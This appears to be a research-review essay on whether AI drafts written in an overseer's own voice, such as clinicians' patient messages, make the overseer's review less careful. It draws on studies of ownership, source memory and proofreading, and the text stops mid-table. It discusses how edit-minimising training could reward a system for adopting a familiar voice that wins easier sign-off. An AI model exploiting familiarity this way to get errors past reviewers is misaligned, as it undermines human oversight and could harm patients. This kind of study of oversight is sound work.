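# Does AI output written in the overseer's own voice weaken the overseer's review?

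## What it means for an AI to write in its overseer's voice

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, now write first drafts of emails, medical notes, reports and decisions that go out under a person's name. Usually an overseer, who may be a person or a second AI model, has to check the draft before it takes effect. After the overseer's approval, called the sign-off, the message goes out or the note enters the file on the overseer's authority. Many of these systems can also imitate the way the overseer writes.

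Some hospitals use AI to draft messages that clinicians send to patients. Memorial Hermann (2026), a hospital system in Houston, says that when a clinician opens a patient's test results, Art, an AI tool inside the health-record software Epic, provides a draft note to the patient that the clinician can edit and personalize. WashU IT, the computing department of Washington University in St. Louis, describes similar drafts for replies to patients' questions and stresses that the AI never sends a message itself. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* prints one such draft beside the message the physician sent. The patient's knee had improved, an elbow hurt, and no test results were available yet. The draft covered this in 103 words, including a possible x-ray or physical therapy and an invitation to book another appointment. The physician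 sent 59 words. The physician had to read the draft to cut it nearly in half, so its wordiness was a reason to go over every sentence.

Now suppose the tool had learned from the physician's old messages and written a 59-word message in the physician's own clipped style, with the usual greeting and sign-off. Suppose also that the sentence about test results was wrong because an abnormal result had come in that morning. Would the physician still catch the mistake if the style needed no editing?

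The question is whether an overseer checks a draft less well because it sounds like their own writing. The evidence is indirect because researchers have mostly used separate studies to measure how well models copy a voice, how people feel about the drafts they edit, and how often reviewers miss mistakes.

### Ways of acquiring a voice

Voice match is how closely a draft's style (its word choice, sentence rhythm, formality and structure) resembles the overseer's own writing. The easiest way to get it is to put some of the overseer's old messages into the prompt, the text that a model receives along with a request. Hong and Li (2026), in *Personalized Language Models for One-to-Many Private Communications*, tried this with the mail of eight people from Enron, the energy company whose internal email became public after its collapse. For each incoming message, their software looked up at most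 three earlier exchanges on similar matters and gave them to GPT-5.6 with the message. They then compared the model's reply with the employee's actual reply on 20 numerical features of style and averaged the squared differences. Adding the old exchanges reduced this error from 0.096 to 0.051. A more elaborate system, which also tracked how each person's wording toward each contact changed over time, reduced it only slightly further, to 0.043, and Hong and Li could not show that any single component of that system reliably helped.

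A model can also imitate a style from a description instead of samples. *GhostWriter* (Yeh, Ramos and colleagues, 2024) describes a text editor that analyses the user's document after every 100 new characters and summarises its style under five headings: tone, voice, word choice, sentence structure and paragraph structure. For a curt manager, the summary might be "direct, informal, no greeting, one request per paragraph" (an invented example). The model then follows the summary when it writes. Users can read and edit the summary, so they can at least see what the system has picked up about them.

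Fine-tuning changes the model itself. In *Panza*, Nicolicioiu, Iofinova and colleagues (2024) collected emails a person had sent and had a model write an instruction that could have produced each one, such as a request to write to Joanne and set up a meeting on Wednesday. They then trained a small model to write the real email from the instruction, which usually took less than an hour. With 75 to 100 emails, the model's wording overlapped with the person's real messages about as much as when it was trained on the full archive, although a separate measure of style kept improving with more data.

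The last method learns from the overseer's edits to earlier drafts. If someone deletes "I hope this message finds you well" three times, the system can stop writing it. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024), Gao, Taymanov and colleagues gave a model pairs of drafts and corrected versions, had it explain the corrections in short phrases, and had it use those phrases to write the next email. The explanations often captured only some of what the user wanted. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025) also objects that a user who edits starts from the assistant's draft, so the quality of that draft can limit the quality of the result. Its method instead infers the style from texts that the user wrote alone.

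Learning from edits deserves a closer look, because it builds the overseer's behaviour into the training goal. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, write *y* for the draft and *y′* for what the user makes of it. The cost of the draft is

c = Δ(y, y′),

where Δ counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions, in fragments of words, that turn one text into the other. The system can imitate *y′* directly, or learn that *y′* is better than *y*, or treat the cost as a penalty and try to reduce it. Whichever it does, the aim is a low total cost over future drafts. If the user changes nothing, the cost is zero.

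This formula distinguishes a corrected dose from a changed greeting only by the length of the edit. An unedited draft counts as a complete success, whether the user read it closely or barely glanced at it. Misra and colleagues reason that people will edit their own messages sensibly because they have a stake in them, which is plausible as a first approximation. But if a familiar voice makes people edit less for reasons unrelated to quality, a system of this kind would learn to use that voice more. The experiments used simulated users, so whether this happens with real ones is an open question.

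Commercial products already offer ordinary users drafts in their own voice. Google Workspace's *Improvements To Help Me Write in Gmail* (2026) announced drafts that match the tone and style of a user's earlier emails, and suggested using them for progress reports to leadership, messages between teachers and parents, and grant proposals. Fortune (2026) reported, citing Google, that Gmail's assistant learns a person's typical greetings and sign-offs from past mail, and that 70% of enterprise users of the drafting tool took its suggestion. That figure predates the May announcement of style matching, and it counts users, not how carefully they read each draft. Medical software seems to be less far along. The hospital descriptions above don't mention imitating individual clinicians, though Epic's tool for writing up appointments lets clinicians set the structure of a note by voice command, according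 to Healthcare Dive. Some personal agents now send email from the accounts a user connects to them, and the user may approve an instruction without ever seeing the text.

### How close the imitation comes

Models already imitate people's short business emails well enough to get past many readers. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) gave several models five writing samples from each of 400 ordinary authors and asked for new texts on set content. They then tested the results with classifiers that guess who wrote a text. For genuine Enron emails, the true author was among the classifier's top five guesses about 80% of the time. For imitations by four of the models, the imitated author was in the top five 56 to 62% of the time, compared with 27 to 29% when the same models had seen no samples. The models were much worse at imitating blogs, where a classifier that judges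 whether two texts share an author accepted only about a fifth of the imitations. Giving the models ten samples instead of two made little difference.

Those models were from the GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 generation, so the weak results on informal writing are probably out of date. The classifiers respond to subject matter as well as style, which makes the exact percentages hard to interpret.

Readers who know the writer are a more relevant test, though the one in *Panza* was tiny. Nicolicioiu and colleagues showed acquaintances 25 genuine emails and 25 from each of three kinds of model, and told them that a computer had written some. The acquaintances suspected 6 of the genuine emails, 7 from models trained on most of a person's archive, 8 from models trained on only 75 emails, and 16 from a model without fine-tuning. Evaluators varied a lot. One rejected all five emails from the model trained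 on most of a friend's archive, while two others rejected none.

The earliest evidence from a mass-market product concerns an Outlook feature called "Sound Like Me", which drafts messages in a style learned from the user's Sent Items folder. Edelman and Ngwe's *Sound Like Me* reports a randomized experiment in which users struggled to tell the feature's messages from human-written ones, and in one version of the comparison did worse than guessing. They also rated its messages as clearer and more concise, and said they would rather receive its rewrite than the human original. The feature's output was therefore closer to an improved version of the user's style than to a copy, so if such drafts do win easier approval, their clarity could be as responsible as their familiarity.

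How the draft sounds to the person whose voice it imitates matters most for sign-off. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao et al., 2026) studied this with 81 people, using tasks where style matters, such as wedding vows, eulogies and letters of apology. Each participant wrote two texts alone. For four other texts, participants supplied the details, an OpenAI model wrote a generic draft, and they edited it for at least two minutes until it sounded like them. For example, they changed "cozy" to "comfortable", and shortened "an amazing spirit, one whose generosity knew no bounds" to "an amazing man".

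Editing moved the texts toward the participant's own writing and away from the model's, but they stayed much closer to the model's, according to a program that compares writing styles. Participants nonetheless rated the edited drafts and the texts they had written alone as practically equal in how well they represented their personal style. Their judgments correlated only weakly with the program's measurements, at about 0.24.

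People may recognize their own voices better than this result suggests. The program had only two unassisted texts per person, and those came from different tasks (a eulogy, say, compared with a set of vows). It may also have picked up features of style that nobody cares about. And since the whole assignment was editing, people may have felt that the result was theirs because they had worked on it. Still, the result suggests that a draft can pass as "me" well before it matches closely by any measure. On this evidence, a tool that imitates the overseer from the start would not need a very close match to pass. Baumler and colleagues planted no errors in the drafts, so their experiment doesn't show whether people also stop checking a text that sounds like them. Participants did report correcting factual content in about 31% of the drafts, which is some evidence that they were reading for more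 than tone.

### Style, ownership, authorship and agreement

It is easy to slide from "this sounds like me" to "this is what I think". At least four separate things are involved.

Voice match concerns the text alone, and a computer can estimate it by comparing a draft with the overseer's old emails. Felt authorship is the overseer's sense that a text is their own, whoever wrote it. Psychologists call this psychological ownership and have to ask people about it to measure it. Actual authorship depends on who chose the words. People keep track of it through source memory, the memory of where a sentence came from rather than what it said. Agreement with the content means that the overseer has understood the draft's claims, believes them, and wants to make them.

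Any of these can occur without the others. Participants in Baumler and colleagues' study felt a strong sense of authorship over texts whose style was still mostly the model's. A physician who types the wrong dose by mistake is the sentence's actual author, and its style is theirs, but they would disown it on a second look. A physician can also agree with every word of a colleague's answer and forward it without having written any of it.

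Medical drafting also shows that matching a clinician's style doesn't guarantee matching the content. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on 144,000 real exchanges between patients and clinicians, then compared their drafts with replies by expert clinicians. The score combined how much of the draft the clinician could keep with how much of the clinician's own reply it already contained. On a scale from 0 to 1, training raised the average from 0.10 to 0.14. When the researchers checked only whether a draft covered the same kinds of topic, such as reassurance or follow-up plans, the score was about 0.6. Sarah Preum, one of the researchers, said in Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) that AI can "sound like a doctor but not think like one." A low score doesn't prove that a draft is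 wrong, since two good clinicians will also answer the same patient differently, and larger models may do better. But even after training on thousands of clinicians' replies, these models mostly left out what the expert would have said.

An overseer's sign-off is supposed to certify that they agree with the content. The worry is that one of the other three replaces that agreement, so the overseer approves a claim because its wording feels familiar.

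### Telling a worse reviewer from a more reluctant one

Testing that worry requires a definition of good review. Scrutiny is the effort and attention an overseer spends on finding what is wrong with a draft, rather than on polishing its wording. Researchers cannot observe scrutiny directly, so they usually insert deliberate mistakes, called planted errors, and count how many the reviewer catches. The miss rate is the share of erroneous drafts that a reviewer approves without correcting the error.

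The edit rate, which is the share of drafts that a reviewer changes, is much easier to collect than the miss rate but much less informative. A reviewer who rewrites every greeting but never checks the facts has an edit rate of 100% and a miss rate of 100%. A better voice match also lowers the edit rate of a careful reviewer, who has less wording to fix. A drop in edits after a company switches on a style feature is therefore weak evidence that anyone has stopped reading.

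The miss rate also has a weakness, because a reviewer can bring it to zero by objecting to everything. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, deals with this by counting false alarms as well. It assumes that every draft arouses some degree of suspicion, and that the reviewer flags a draft when the suspicion exceeds a personal threshold. Faulty drafts arouse more suspicion on average than sound ones, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two groups' averages in standard deviations, and it measures how well the reviewer can tell faulty drafts from sound ones. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. A positive c means that the reviewer is reluctant to object.

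Let H be the share of faulty drafts that the reviewer flags and F the share of sound drafts flagged by mistake. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve (0.5 becomes 0, and 0.84 becomes roughly 1).

Take an invented batch of 100 drafts, 10 of them faulty, and two reviewers who each read all of them.

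| | Faulty drafts flagged (of 10) | Sound drafts flagged (of 90) | Miss rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 7 | 5 | 30% | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Reviewer B | 4 | 2 | 60% | 1.8 | 1.1 |

For A, H is 0.70 and F is 5/90, or 0.056. Their z values are 0.52 and −1.59, so d′ is about 2.1 and c is about 0.5. For B, H is 0.40 and F is 0.022. Their z values are −0.25 and −2.01, so d′ is about 1.8 and c is about 1.1.

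B misses twice as many faulty drafts as A, and the natural reading is that B is much worse at spotting errors. The numbers point elsewhere. If B kept the same eye for errors but adopted A's threshold, B would catch about 6.3 of the 10 faulty drafts, nearly as many as A, at the price of about 7 false alarms. If A adopted B's threshold, A's catch would fall from 7 to about 4.7. Most of the gap between them comes from B's unwillingness to object, and only a small part from a weaker ability to tell good drafts from bad. (A real study would need far more than ten faulty drafts. With so few, each d′ is uncertain by roughly half a point either way, which is more than the difference between A and B.)

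A familiar voice could affect either d′ or c. An overseer who skims because the text reads smoothly takes in less of it, so d′ should fall. An overseer who reads every word but feels that a draft in their own style is probably fine will let doubtful cases through, so c should rise. Either change would cause more missed errors, but the remedies differ because a lower threshold for objecting does little for someone who never saw the problem.

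There are roughly three views on how voice match affects review. The first is that it lowers scrutiny, because people have trouble seeing faults in text that reads like their own. The second is that it preserves or even improves scrutiny, because an overseer who doesn't have to fix the wording can spend the time on the facts and will notice a claim they would never make. The third is that voice matters little compared with automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system's output, or its lack of warnings, instead of checking for oneself. Supporters of this view can point to physicians who missed errors in AI drafts that weren't written to sound like them.

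## The view that a familiar voice lowers scrutiny

On this view, the 59-word message feels like the physician's own writing because it is in the physician's style. People don't check their own writing very hard, so the physician checks the message about as lightly and sends it with the wrong sentence about test results still in it.

This view depends on several assumptions. Readers must use style as a clue to who wrote a text, even when they know that software wrote it. The physician knew this, having seen the draft appear next to the patient's question. The resulting feeling of authorship must affect judgment the way real authorship does; merely liking the message isn't enough. People must also be lenient about whether the claims in their own work are true, since that is what matters for sign-off. A tendency to overlook one's own typing errors would be a smaller problem, and researchers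 who study proofreading disagree about whether even that exists.

The best evidence concerns leniency.

### Leniency toward one's own reasoning

In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016), Trouche, Johansson and colleagues tricked people into judging their own arguments as if a stranger had made them. They recruited 237 people on a website for small paid tasks and gave them five logic problems, each with one premise left unstated. In a problem of this kind, people might be told that none of the apples in a shop are organic and asked what follows about the shop's fruit. The correct answer is that some of it isn't organic, and a tempting wrong answer is that none of it is. Participants chose one of five answers to each problem and typed a reason.

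Right afterwards, participants saw the problems again and could change their answers. Each problem came with a reminder of the participant's own answer, and with an answer and argument from "another participant". The reminder was true for four of the problems. For the other one, the researchers attributed to participants an answer they had not given, and presented their real answer and the argument they had typed as the other participant's. The falsely attributed answer was the correct one if the participant had originally answered wrongly, and the most common mistake if they had answered correctly.

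Of the 108 people in the analysis who didn't report noticing the swap, 56% rejected the argument they had written minutes before. They rejected it more often when it supported an invalid answer (66%) than a valid one (41%), so they weren't just being contrary.

A second experiment, with 174 people, added a baseline. Participants gave a quick, intuitive answer, then had to justify it and could revise it as they did so, and then saw the swapped problem. Of those who missed the swap, 58% rejected their own argument, again more often when their answer was invalid (69%) than when it was valid (43%). While justifying their quick answers, the same people had changed only 20% of the invalid ones and 24% of the valid ones.

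In signal detection terms, an abandoned invalid answer in these figures is a hit and an abandoned valid answer is a false alarm. By a rough calculation, d′ was about −0.1 when people were justifying their own answers, so they couldn't tell valid answers from invalid ones at all, and c was about 0.8, a strong reluctance to object. When they thought a stranger had written the argument, d′ was about 0.7 and c about −0.2. With 86 people, each d′ is uncertain by about 0.3, but both measures still moved a lot in the direction this view predicts.

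The most obvious weakness is that the analysis leaves out participants who said they had noticed the trick. When the researchers described it at the end, 53% of participants in the first experiment and 46% in the second said they had noticed. The researchers had to exclude them, since someone who recognizes their own argument isn't judging it as a stranger's. But people who had solved the problem correctly were much more likely to notice (64% against 41% in the first experiment). In a blog post that shares the paper's title, *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Neuroskeptic (2015) suggests that some of those who remained weren't paying much attention to the problems or to their own answers.

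Probably fewer than half noticed, because only about a third of those who claimed to have noticed in the first experiment could say which problem the researchers had altered. But some people who seem to miss a swap may be deferring to the experimenter. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* reports three experiments in which people were more likely to report a swap when the experimenter seemed less reliable. However, Trouche and colleagues promised half of the participants in their second experiment that they would be paid whatever they said, and this made no difference.

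The sample's inattention seems like less of a problem for studying sign-off than for the psychology of reasoning, because an overseer approving the fortieth draft of the day isn't paying much attention either. But we can't infer much about careful reviewers from the 56% figure.

A more serious problem is that the swap both made the argument look like a stranger's and made it support an answer that participants believed they had rejected. Trouche and colleagues point out that people check an argument more thoroughly when they disagree with its conclusion. They treat leniency toward one's own arguments as one instance of this, since people normally agree with what they argue for. If that's right, authorship may matter only because it usually comes with agreement. An overseer would then be just as lenient toward a colleague's argument for a conclusion the overseer already accepts, whatever voice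 it was written in. The swap also showed the correct answer to everyone who had originally been wrong, which must have made bad arguments easier to reject.

There doesn't appear to be an independent replication of the logic experiment. The same group's follow-up, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, dropped the arguments and used numbers. In four experiments participants estimated life expectancy in eight countries, then saw each estimate again beside another person's and could revise it. The weight they gave to the other person's estimate was

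w = |f − i| / |a − i|,

where *i* is the estimate labelled as the participant's own, *a* is the other person's, and *f* is the final answer. Someone who moves from 70 to 72 after seeing 80 has given the other estimate a weight of 0.2, and an even compromise would be 0.5. On one or two questions the researchers again switched the labels, so that the "other person's" estimate was the participant's real one.

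Far fewer people noticed this time, between 16% and 32%. On average, the rest gave more weight to the number labelled as their own than to their real estimate, which got a weight of 0.39 in the first experiment and between 0.22 and 0.29 in the other three.

This is good evidence that people favor something when they believe it is their own. It also makes the logic result harder to interpret. If people stick with "their" answer even when there is no argument to criticize, some of those who rejected their own argument in 2016 may also have been sticking with "their" answer, without reading the argument critically. That wouldn't easily explain why they rejected bad arguments more often than good ones, though the correct answer on the screen might.

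*People see more of their biases in algorithms* (2024) provides a cleaner test because it changes the stated author without creating a disagreement. Participants rated Uber drivers or Airbnb listings, with a photograph or a name that could bias them, and later judged how much bias a summary of the ratings showed. Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows*, written by one of the researchers, describes the last of nine experiments, in which everyone saw their own ratings but some were told that the ratings came from an algorithm trained on their decisions. Those people saw more bias in the ratings and were more likely to correct them.

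People go easier on identical material when they believe it is theirs, and they fix less of it. This is probably the best support for the leniency step, though people may have reasons to deny their own bias that don't apply to an ordinary mistake, such as a wrong lab result. But the experiment is a problem for the rest of the argument, because the participants knew that the algorithm had learned from them and still judged it about as critically as they judged other people. A writing tool trained on someone's old email is very similar. Going by these results, if the physician thinks of the draft as the tool's work, they will review it more critically, however familiar the style.

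Mercier and Sperber (2019) argue that the speaker's standing should affect how much effort people put into understanding an argument, but not the conclusion they reach with a given amount of effort. In a test they report, the source didn't seem to matter when people judged equally strong arguments from highly trusted and highly distrusted sources. Their theory allows for a familiar voice to lower scrutiny, since scrutiny is a form of effort, but their result gives no sign that this happens.

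### Losing track of the author

The view therefore holds only if overseers forget that the AI wrote the draft, or at least stop treating it as someone else's work. They could well forget, because source memory is worse than most people assume. On the leading account, memories aren't labeled with their origin, so people infer it from whatever they retained, such as what the page looked like, where they were, or how hard they had to think. When they retain little of this, they rely on how familiar or easy the material seems.

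*The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works after people write with a chatbot. The 184 participants, from the US and UK, suggested five ideas of one to three words each for each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans, and then wrote one sentence about each idea. At both stages they alternated between working alone and with a chatbot, so every participant produced all four combinations of own and AI-assisted ideas and sentences. When the chatbot was available, the software let them paste and delete but not type, so they had to use the chatbot's text.

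About a week later, the participants saw their 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 they had never seen. For each sentence they recognized, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, and whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI. Fewer than a tenth of the participants had guessed that a memory test was coming. The table gives the estimated chance of a correct answer.

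| Idea | Sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| With AI | Own | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Own | With AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| With AI | With AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

When participants had put an AI idea into their own words, they claimed the idea as their own about 62% of the time, which made them less accurate than chance. They were fairly confident, at 80 out of 100, but their confidence did not usefully indicate whether they were right. They were much better at remembering who had written a sentence. They claimed an AI-assisted sentence as their own 20% of the time when it expressed their idea, and 11% of the time when the idea had also come from the AI.

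The errors about ideas are the most relevant here, because a voice-matched draft also presents an AI's idea in words that resemble the overseer's own. But the participants had written their sentences themselves, which probably helped make the idea feel like theirs, and an overseer who approves a draft hasn't done that work.

The experiment offers some support for the claim that readers use style to decide who wrote something. When asked how they had decided, 58% of participants mentioned features of the writing, such as tone, grammar, length, or whether the English was British or American. Zindulka and colleagues also used a statistical model to separate remembering from guessing. When people had forgotten where an idea came from, they leaned toward claiming it, and guessed AI only 43% of the time. For sentences, they guessed AI 60% of the time, perhaps because the sentences read like a chatbot's.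 This chatbot had seen nothing the participants had written. One that wrote like them would remove that clue, and might even lead people who had forgotten to guess that the sentence was theirs. The experiment did not test such a chatbot, so this is speculation.

The delay also limits how far the result applies. A physician who approves a message ten seconds after it appears hasn't forgotten where it came from. Source memory matters more when someone assembles a report over several weeks from their own notes and a tool's drafts, then reads it through once before signing.

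People can adopt ideas much faster than that, though. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens while people write. They analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions from an earlier experiment, in which people wrote a short statement on whether social media is good for society. In 462 sessions, people wrote alone. In the others, an assistant offered to continue the text whenever the writer paused for about two seconds. The experimenters had set it up to argue either for or against social media.

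People with the assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% faster. Reading suggestions seems to have used up much of the time they saved by writing less. Their choice of topics also changed. People who saw at least one suggestion on a topic, such as addiction or contact with friends, had about four times the odds of covering that topic in the essay. In the parts they wrote themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high, and each further suggestion on a topic was associated with about two more words of their own on it.

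Some of the influence must run from the writer to the assistant, because an assistant that continues the writer's text will suggest sentences about loneliness to someone already writing about loneliness. But the writers hadn't chosen their assistants, and those with the critical one wrote more about addiction and bullying than those with the positive one or none, so the assistant did supply some of the topics. It ran on GPT-3, a model from 2020, and was deliberately opinionated, so the effect sizes are a poor guide to current products.

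Bhat and colleagues also interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions to them. One said of the moment a suggestion appeared, "now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." Most said they accepted a suggestion if they broadly agreed with it, and some said they accepted one if it merely didn't contradict them. They felt in control because they could change the text later.

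One interviewee rejected a suggestion they didn't disagree with because they preferred to "articulate in my own way". Others accepted suggestions and then reworded them to sound more like themselves. A tool that already sounded like the writer would remove this reason to reject or reword suggestions, which is the closest thing in the study to direct support for the view. It is less clear how much checking would be lost as a result. People who reworded a suggestion usually kept its main idea, and one participant said, "It's the same ideas, but just written differently." If overseers mostly respond to an unfamiliar voice by rewording the text, a closer match would save them some typing and weaken their review very little.

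People can also adopt a text they did not choose. Psychologists use the term choice blindness for failing to notice that someone has swapped one's choice for another. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to pick the better of two chatbot answers and explain why. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected, under a heading that identified it as their choice. They missed 91% of the 200 swaps. One person had chosen an answer that connected Lucifer's title of "morning star" with the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which calls Lucifer himself a planet, this person defended it as "specific and accurate".

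*Self-delivered misinformation* describes a similar effect in witnesses. The researchers altered people's statements about an event they had seen, and most participants went on to justify something that had never happened. Many who missed the change later remembered the event differently. A clinician confirming an AI-written note of their own examination is in an uncomfortably similar position.

In both experiments, however, participants were told that the text was theirs, whereas the maker of a drafting tool usually tells the overseer that the AI wrote it. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports an experiment with 669 writers that gives some reason to doubt that this disclosure would prevent a drop in scrutiny. Writers could edit an AI version of a paragraph about their views and then chose between that version and their own. Some of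 them first had to acknowledge a pop-up warning that AI may distort their writing. Without any warning, people edited 23.1% of the AI paragraphs, and 57.8% strictly preferred the AI's version to their own. The warnings made no reliable difference to either number. So people may put their names to an AI's account of their opinions even when they know that an AI wrote it and that it may be inaccurate. Perhaps the text felt like theirs, or perhaps they thought it was clearer and accepted any distortion, which would have nothing to do with voice.

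### Ease and resemblance

Two further mechanisms could make a familiar voice disarming without any confusion about who wrote the text.

One reason a familiar voice might lower scrutiny is processing fluency, the ease with which a reader takes something in. People tend to mistake this ease for truth. The standard demonstration is the illusory truth effect, a much-replicated finding that people rate statements they have encountered before as truer than new ones. If overseers find their own phrasing easy to read because it is familiar, claims written that way might also seem truer to them.

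The effect of repetition is well established, but the inference from repetition to style is much weaker. The life-expectancy experiments provide only modest evidence. In the first, only the participant's real estimate had appeared before, and it received a weight of 0.39. In the second, both numbers had appeared before, and the weight fell to 0.26. Trouche and colleagues suggest that repetition explains the difference. It may, but the two experiments used separate groups of people, and a third experiment that removed the repetition in another way gave a weight of 0.29, which didn't differ reliably from the weight in the first. The experiments also tested repeated numbers, whereas a new, false sentence in the physician's usual style repeats nothing the physician has said.

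An overseer's own style also may not be the easiest to read. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), people compared pairs of texts and found the human one more readable only about 30% of the time. They also tended to assume that the more readable text was the human one, so readers do seem to infer authorship from ease of reading, often wrongly. This implies that an ordinary chatbot draft is already fluent. Some of the people Bhat and colleagues interviewed accepted suggestions because the prose was so polished, and one took the polish as a sign that the writer knew the subject. If an overseer writes long, tangled sentences, a faithful imitation would be harder to read than the generic draft, so if fluency lowers scrutiny, the overseer would review the imitation more carefully. Fluency is a decent reason to worry about AI drafts in general, but it is a reason to worry about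 voice match only if the overseer writes clearly or finds their own tangled prose easy to read because it is familiar.

The other mechanism is implicit egotism, the tendency to like things because they resemble oneself. For example, people prefer the letters of their own names. Claims that implicit egotism also influences big decisions, such as the choice of a career, are controversial.

*The SPOT Effect* (Gregg, Mahadevan and Sedikides, 2017) reports the nearest experiment on judgments of truth. The researchers introduced participants to a theory about which of two imaginary alien species preyed on the other, then presented pieces of evidence and asked after each one how likely the theory was to be true. Participants rated the theory as more likely when the researchers had arbitrarily told them it was their own than when it belonged to someone named Alex or to nobody. They had no stake in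 imaginary aliens and hadn't thought of the theory themselves, so the result shows that even a very slight connection to the self can influence a judgment about facts.

This isn't quite evidence for implicit egotism, however, because the theory didn't resemble the participants. They were only told that it was theirs. In a third experiment, Gregg and colleagues found that the effect didn't correlate with any of four measures of how much people flatter themselves, so a general fondness for oneself may not be the cause. A physician might well like a message more because it sounds familiar, but this experiment doesn't show whether liking the message would make a wrong test result look right.

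### The step from style to ownership

Nearly all of these experiments change who the reader thinks is responsible for an argument, a number, a set of ratings or a theory by relabelling it. The others change how people produce a text by giving them a chatbot or an opinionated assistant. None rewrites a draft in the reader's style while keeping its content fixed and its author known. There is therefore fairly good evidence that people are lenient toward what they regard as their own. The claim that style alone can make them regard a draft that way rests mostly on what people say about how they guess who wrote a text.

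The best hint that a familiar voice could lower scrutiny comes from an older experiment by Harvey and Harries, which Trouche and colleagues describe. Participants combined forecasts from four advisers. One of the forecasts was either the participant's own earlier forecast or someone else's, and the experimenters labelled it, correctly or incorrectly, as one or the other. Participants gave it the same weight if it was their own, was labelled as their own, or both, and less weight if it was someone else's and labelled that way.

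A similar conflict arises when a draft is marked as AI-written but sounds like the overseer. However, Harvey and Harries's participants were responding to a forecast they had made themselves, so the content was theirs. In the physician's message, only the greeting, rhythm and sign-off are familiar, and the claim about the test results is new. An experiment is still needed to test whether a familiar style alone would outweigh the label.

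## The view that a familiar voice leaves review intact or improves it

The physician's own style might also make the 59-word message easier to check. The physician can read it with little effort and doesn't need to reword anything, which leaves more attention for whether the message is true. And a sentence the physician would never have written should stand out when everything else sounds right.

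For a familiar voice to improve review, easier reading has to free attention, and the overseer has to use that attention to look for errors instead of moving to the next message sooner. Errors also have to be more noticeable in familiar writing than in unfamiliar writing. Psychologists have tested parts of this since the 1980s by having people proofread texts they had read before or had written themselves. People often found more errors in familiar text. It is much less clear how far these findings about typing errors in essays apply to false sentences in messages to patients.

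### Passages people had read before

In Levy's *Proofreading familiar text* (1983), some participants read a correct version of a passage several times before looking for typing errors in a faulty version, while others started with the faulty version. Those who already knew the passage found about 10% more of the errors and worked faster, according to Burgoyne's dissertation, *Automaticity as a Hidden Cost of Expertise* (2019).

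However, every error produced a non-word, such as "ahout" for "about". Someone who already knew the passage could have stopped reading it and scanned for odd strings of letters. A physician who did that with a message to a patient wouldn't be reviewing it.

Levy and Begin (1984), in a sequel also called *Proofreading familiar text*, argued against this explanation. Participants were again faster and more accurate with familiar passages, and they still seemed to process the look and the meaning of the words, only more efficiently. Levy and Begin proposed that readers have limited attention, and that someone who already knows what a passage means needs less of it to follow the sense and has more left for the words on the page.

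*Processing Changes Across Reading Encounters* (Levy, Newell and colleagues, 1986) made the scanning explanation look weaker still. It tested swaps between real words, such as "sale" and "sail" or "major" and "mayor", which nobody can find by looking for strange spellings. According to Burgoyne's account, people who knew the passage still found more of these errors. Readers also got faster with each reading without getting worse at spotting non-words, even when the typescript changed between readings, so they weren't just remembering what the page looked like.

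This is decent evidence that familiarity can free attention for errors. But the participants had read these exact passages, in full, shortly before.

### Essays people had written

Levy's participants hadn't written the passages. Most people believe that writers are bad at proofreading their own work, and the experiment usually cited for this is Daneman and Stainton's from 1993, which Burgoyne describes in detail. Students spent half an hour writing an essay on student life. About 20 minutes later, one group proofread their own essays. A second group proofread another student's essay after reading a correct version of it three times, and a third proofread another student's essay that they hadn't seen before. The researchers had added errors to all of the essays (for example, "student like" for "student life") and told the students they had done so.

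Students found about 20% fewer errors in their own essays than other students found in an essay they had read beforehand. Psychologists call this the self-generation effect in proofreading. This comparison overstates the effect for our purposes, because reading the essay beforehand raised detection by about 7%. Students checking their own essays did only about 13% worse than people seeing an essay for the first time. Burgoyne also points out that the samples were small.

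In a second experiment, the students waited two weeks, and the deficit disappeared. They did as well with their own essays as with someone else's essay that they had read beforehand. Daneman and Stainton concluded that authorship itself wasn't the problem. In their view, some familiarity helps, but a writer who has just finished a text knows it too well to check it properly.

Even if this is right, it is only weak evidence against the view that a familiar voice is harmless. A physician opening a new AI draft has never seen the text before, so they can't be overfamiliar with it in the way a student is with an essay from 20 minutes ago.

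Later results make the effect itself doubtful. Saint-Aubin and Roy-Charland (2012), in *Is Familiarity the All-Purpose Reading Tool?*, had 36 people write an essay and then search for a particular letter in their own essay and in a stranger's. In both essays, they missed the letter more often in common words like "the", as people normally do in this task, but they missed fewer letters overall in their own. If writers barely look at the words in their own texts, they should have missed more, although finding a letter isn't the same as finding an error.

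Burgoyne tried to reproduce the original effect directly, using an eye tracker and enough students to detect a difference as large as Daneman and Stainton's. In the first experiment, 63 students found slightly more errors in their own essays, contrary to the original effect, possibly because they weren't familiar enough with what they had written. So in a second experiment, with 100 students, Burgoyne had half of them study the essay before proofreading it. Each essay contained 20 planted errors, some misspellings and some real words in the wrong place.

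| Essay | Studied beforehand? | Misspellings found | Wrong words found |
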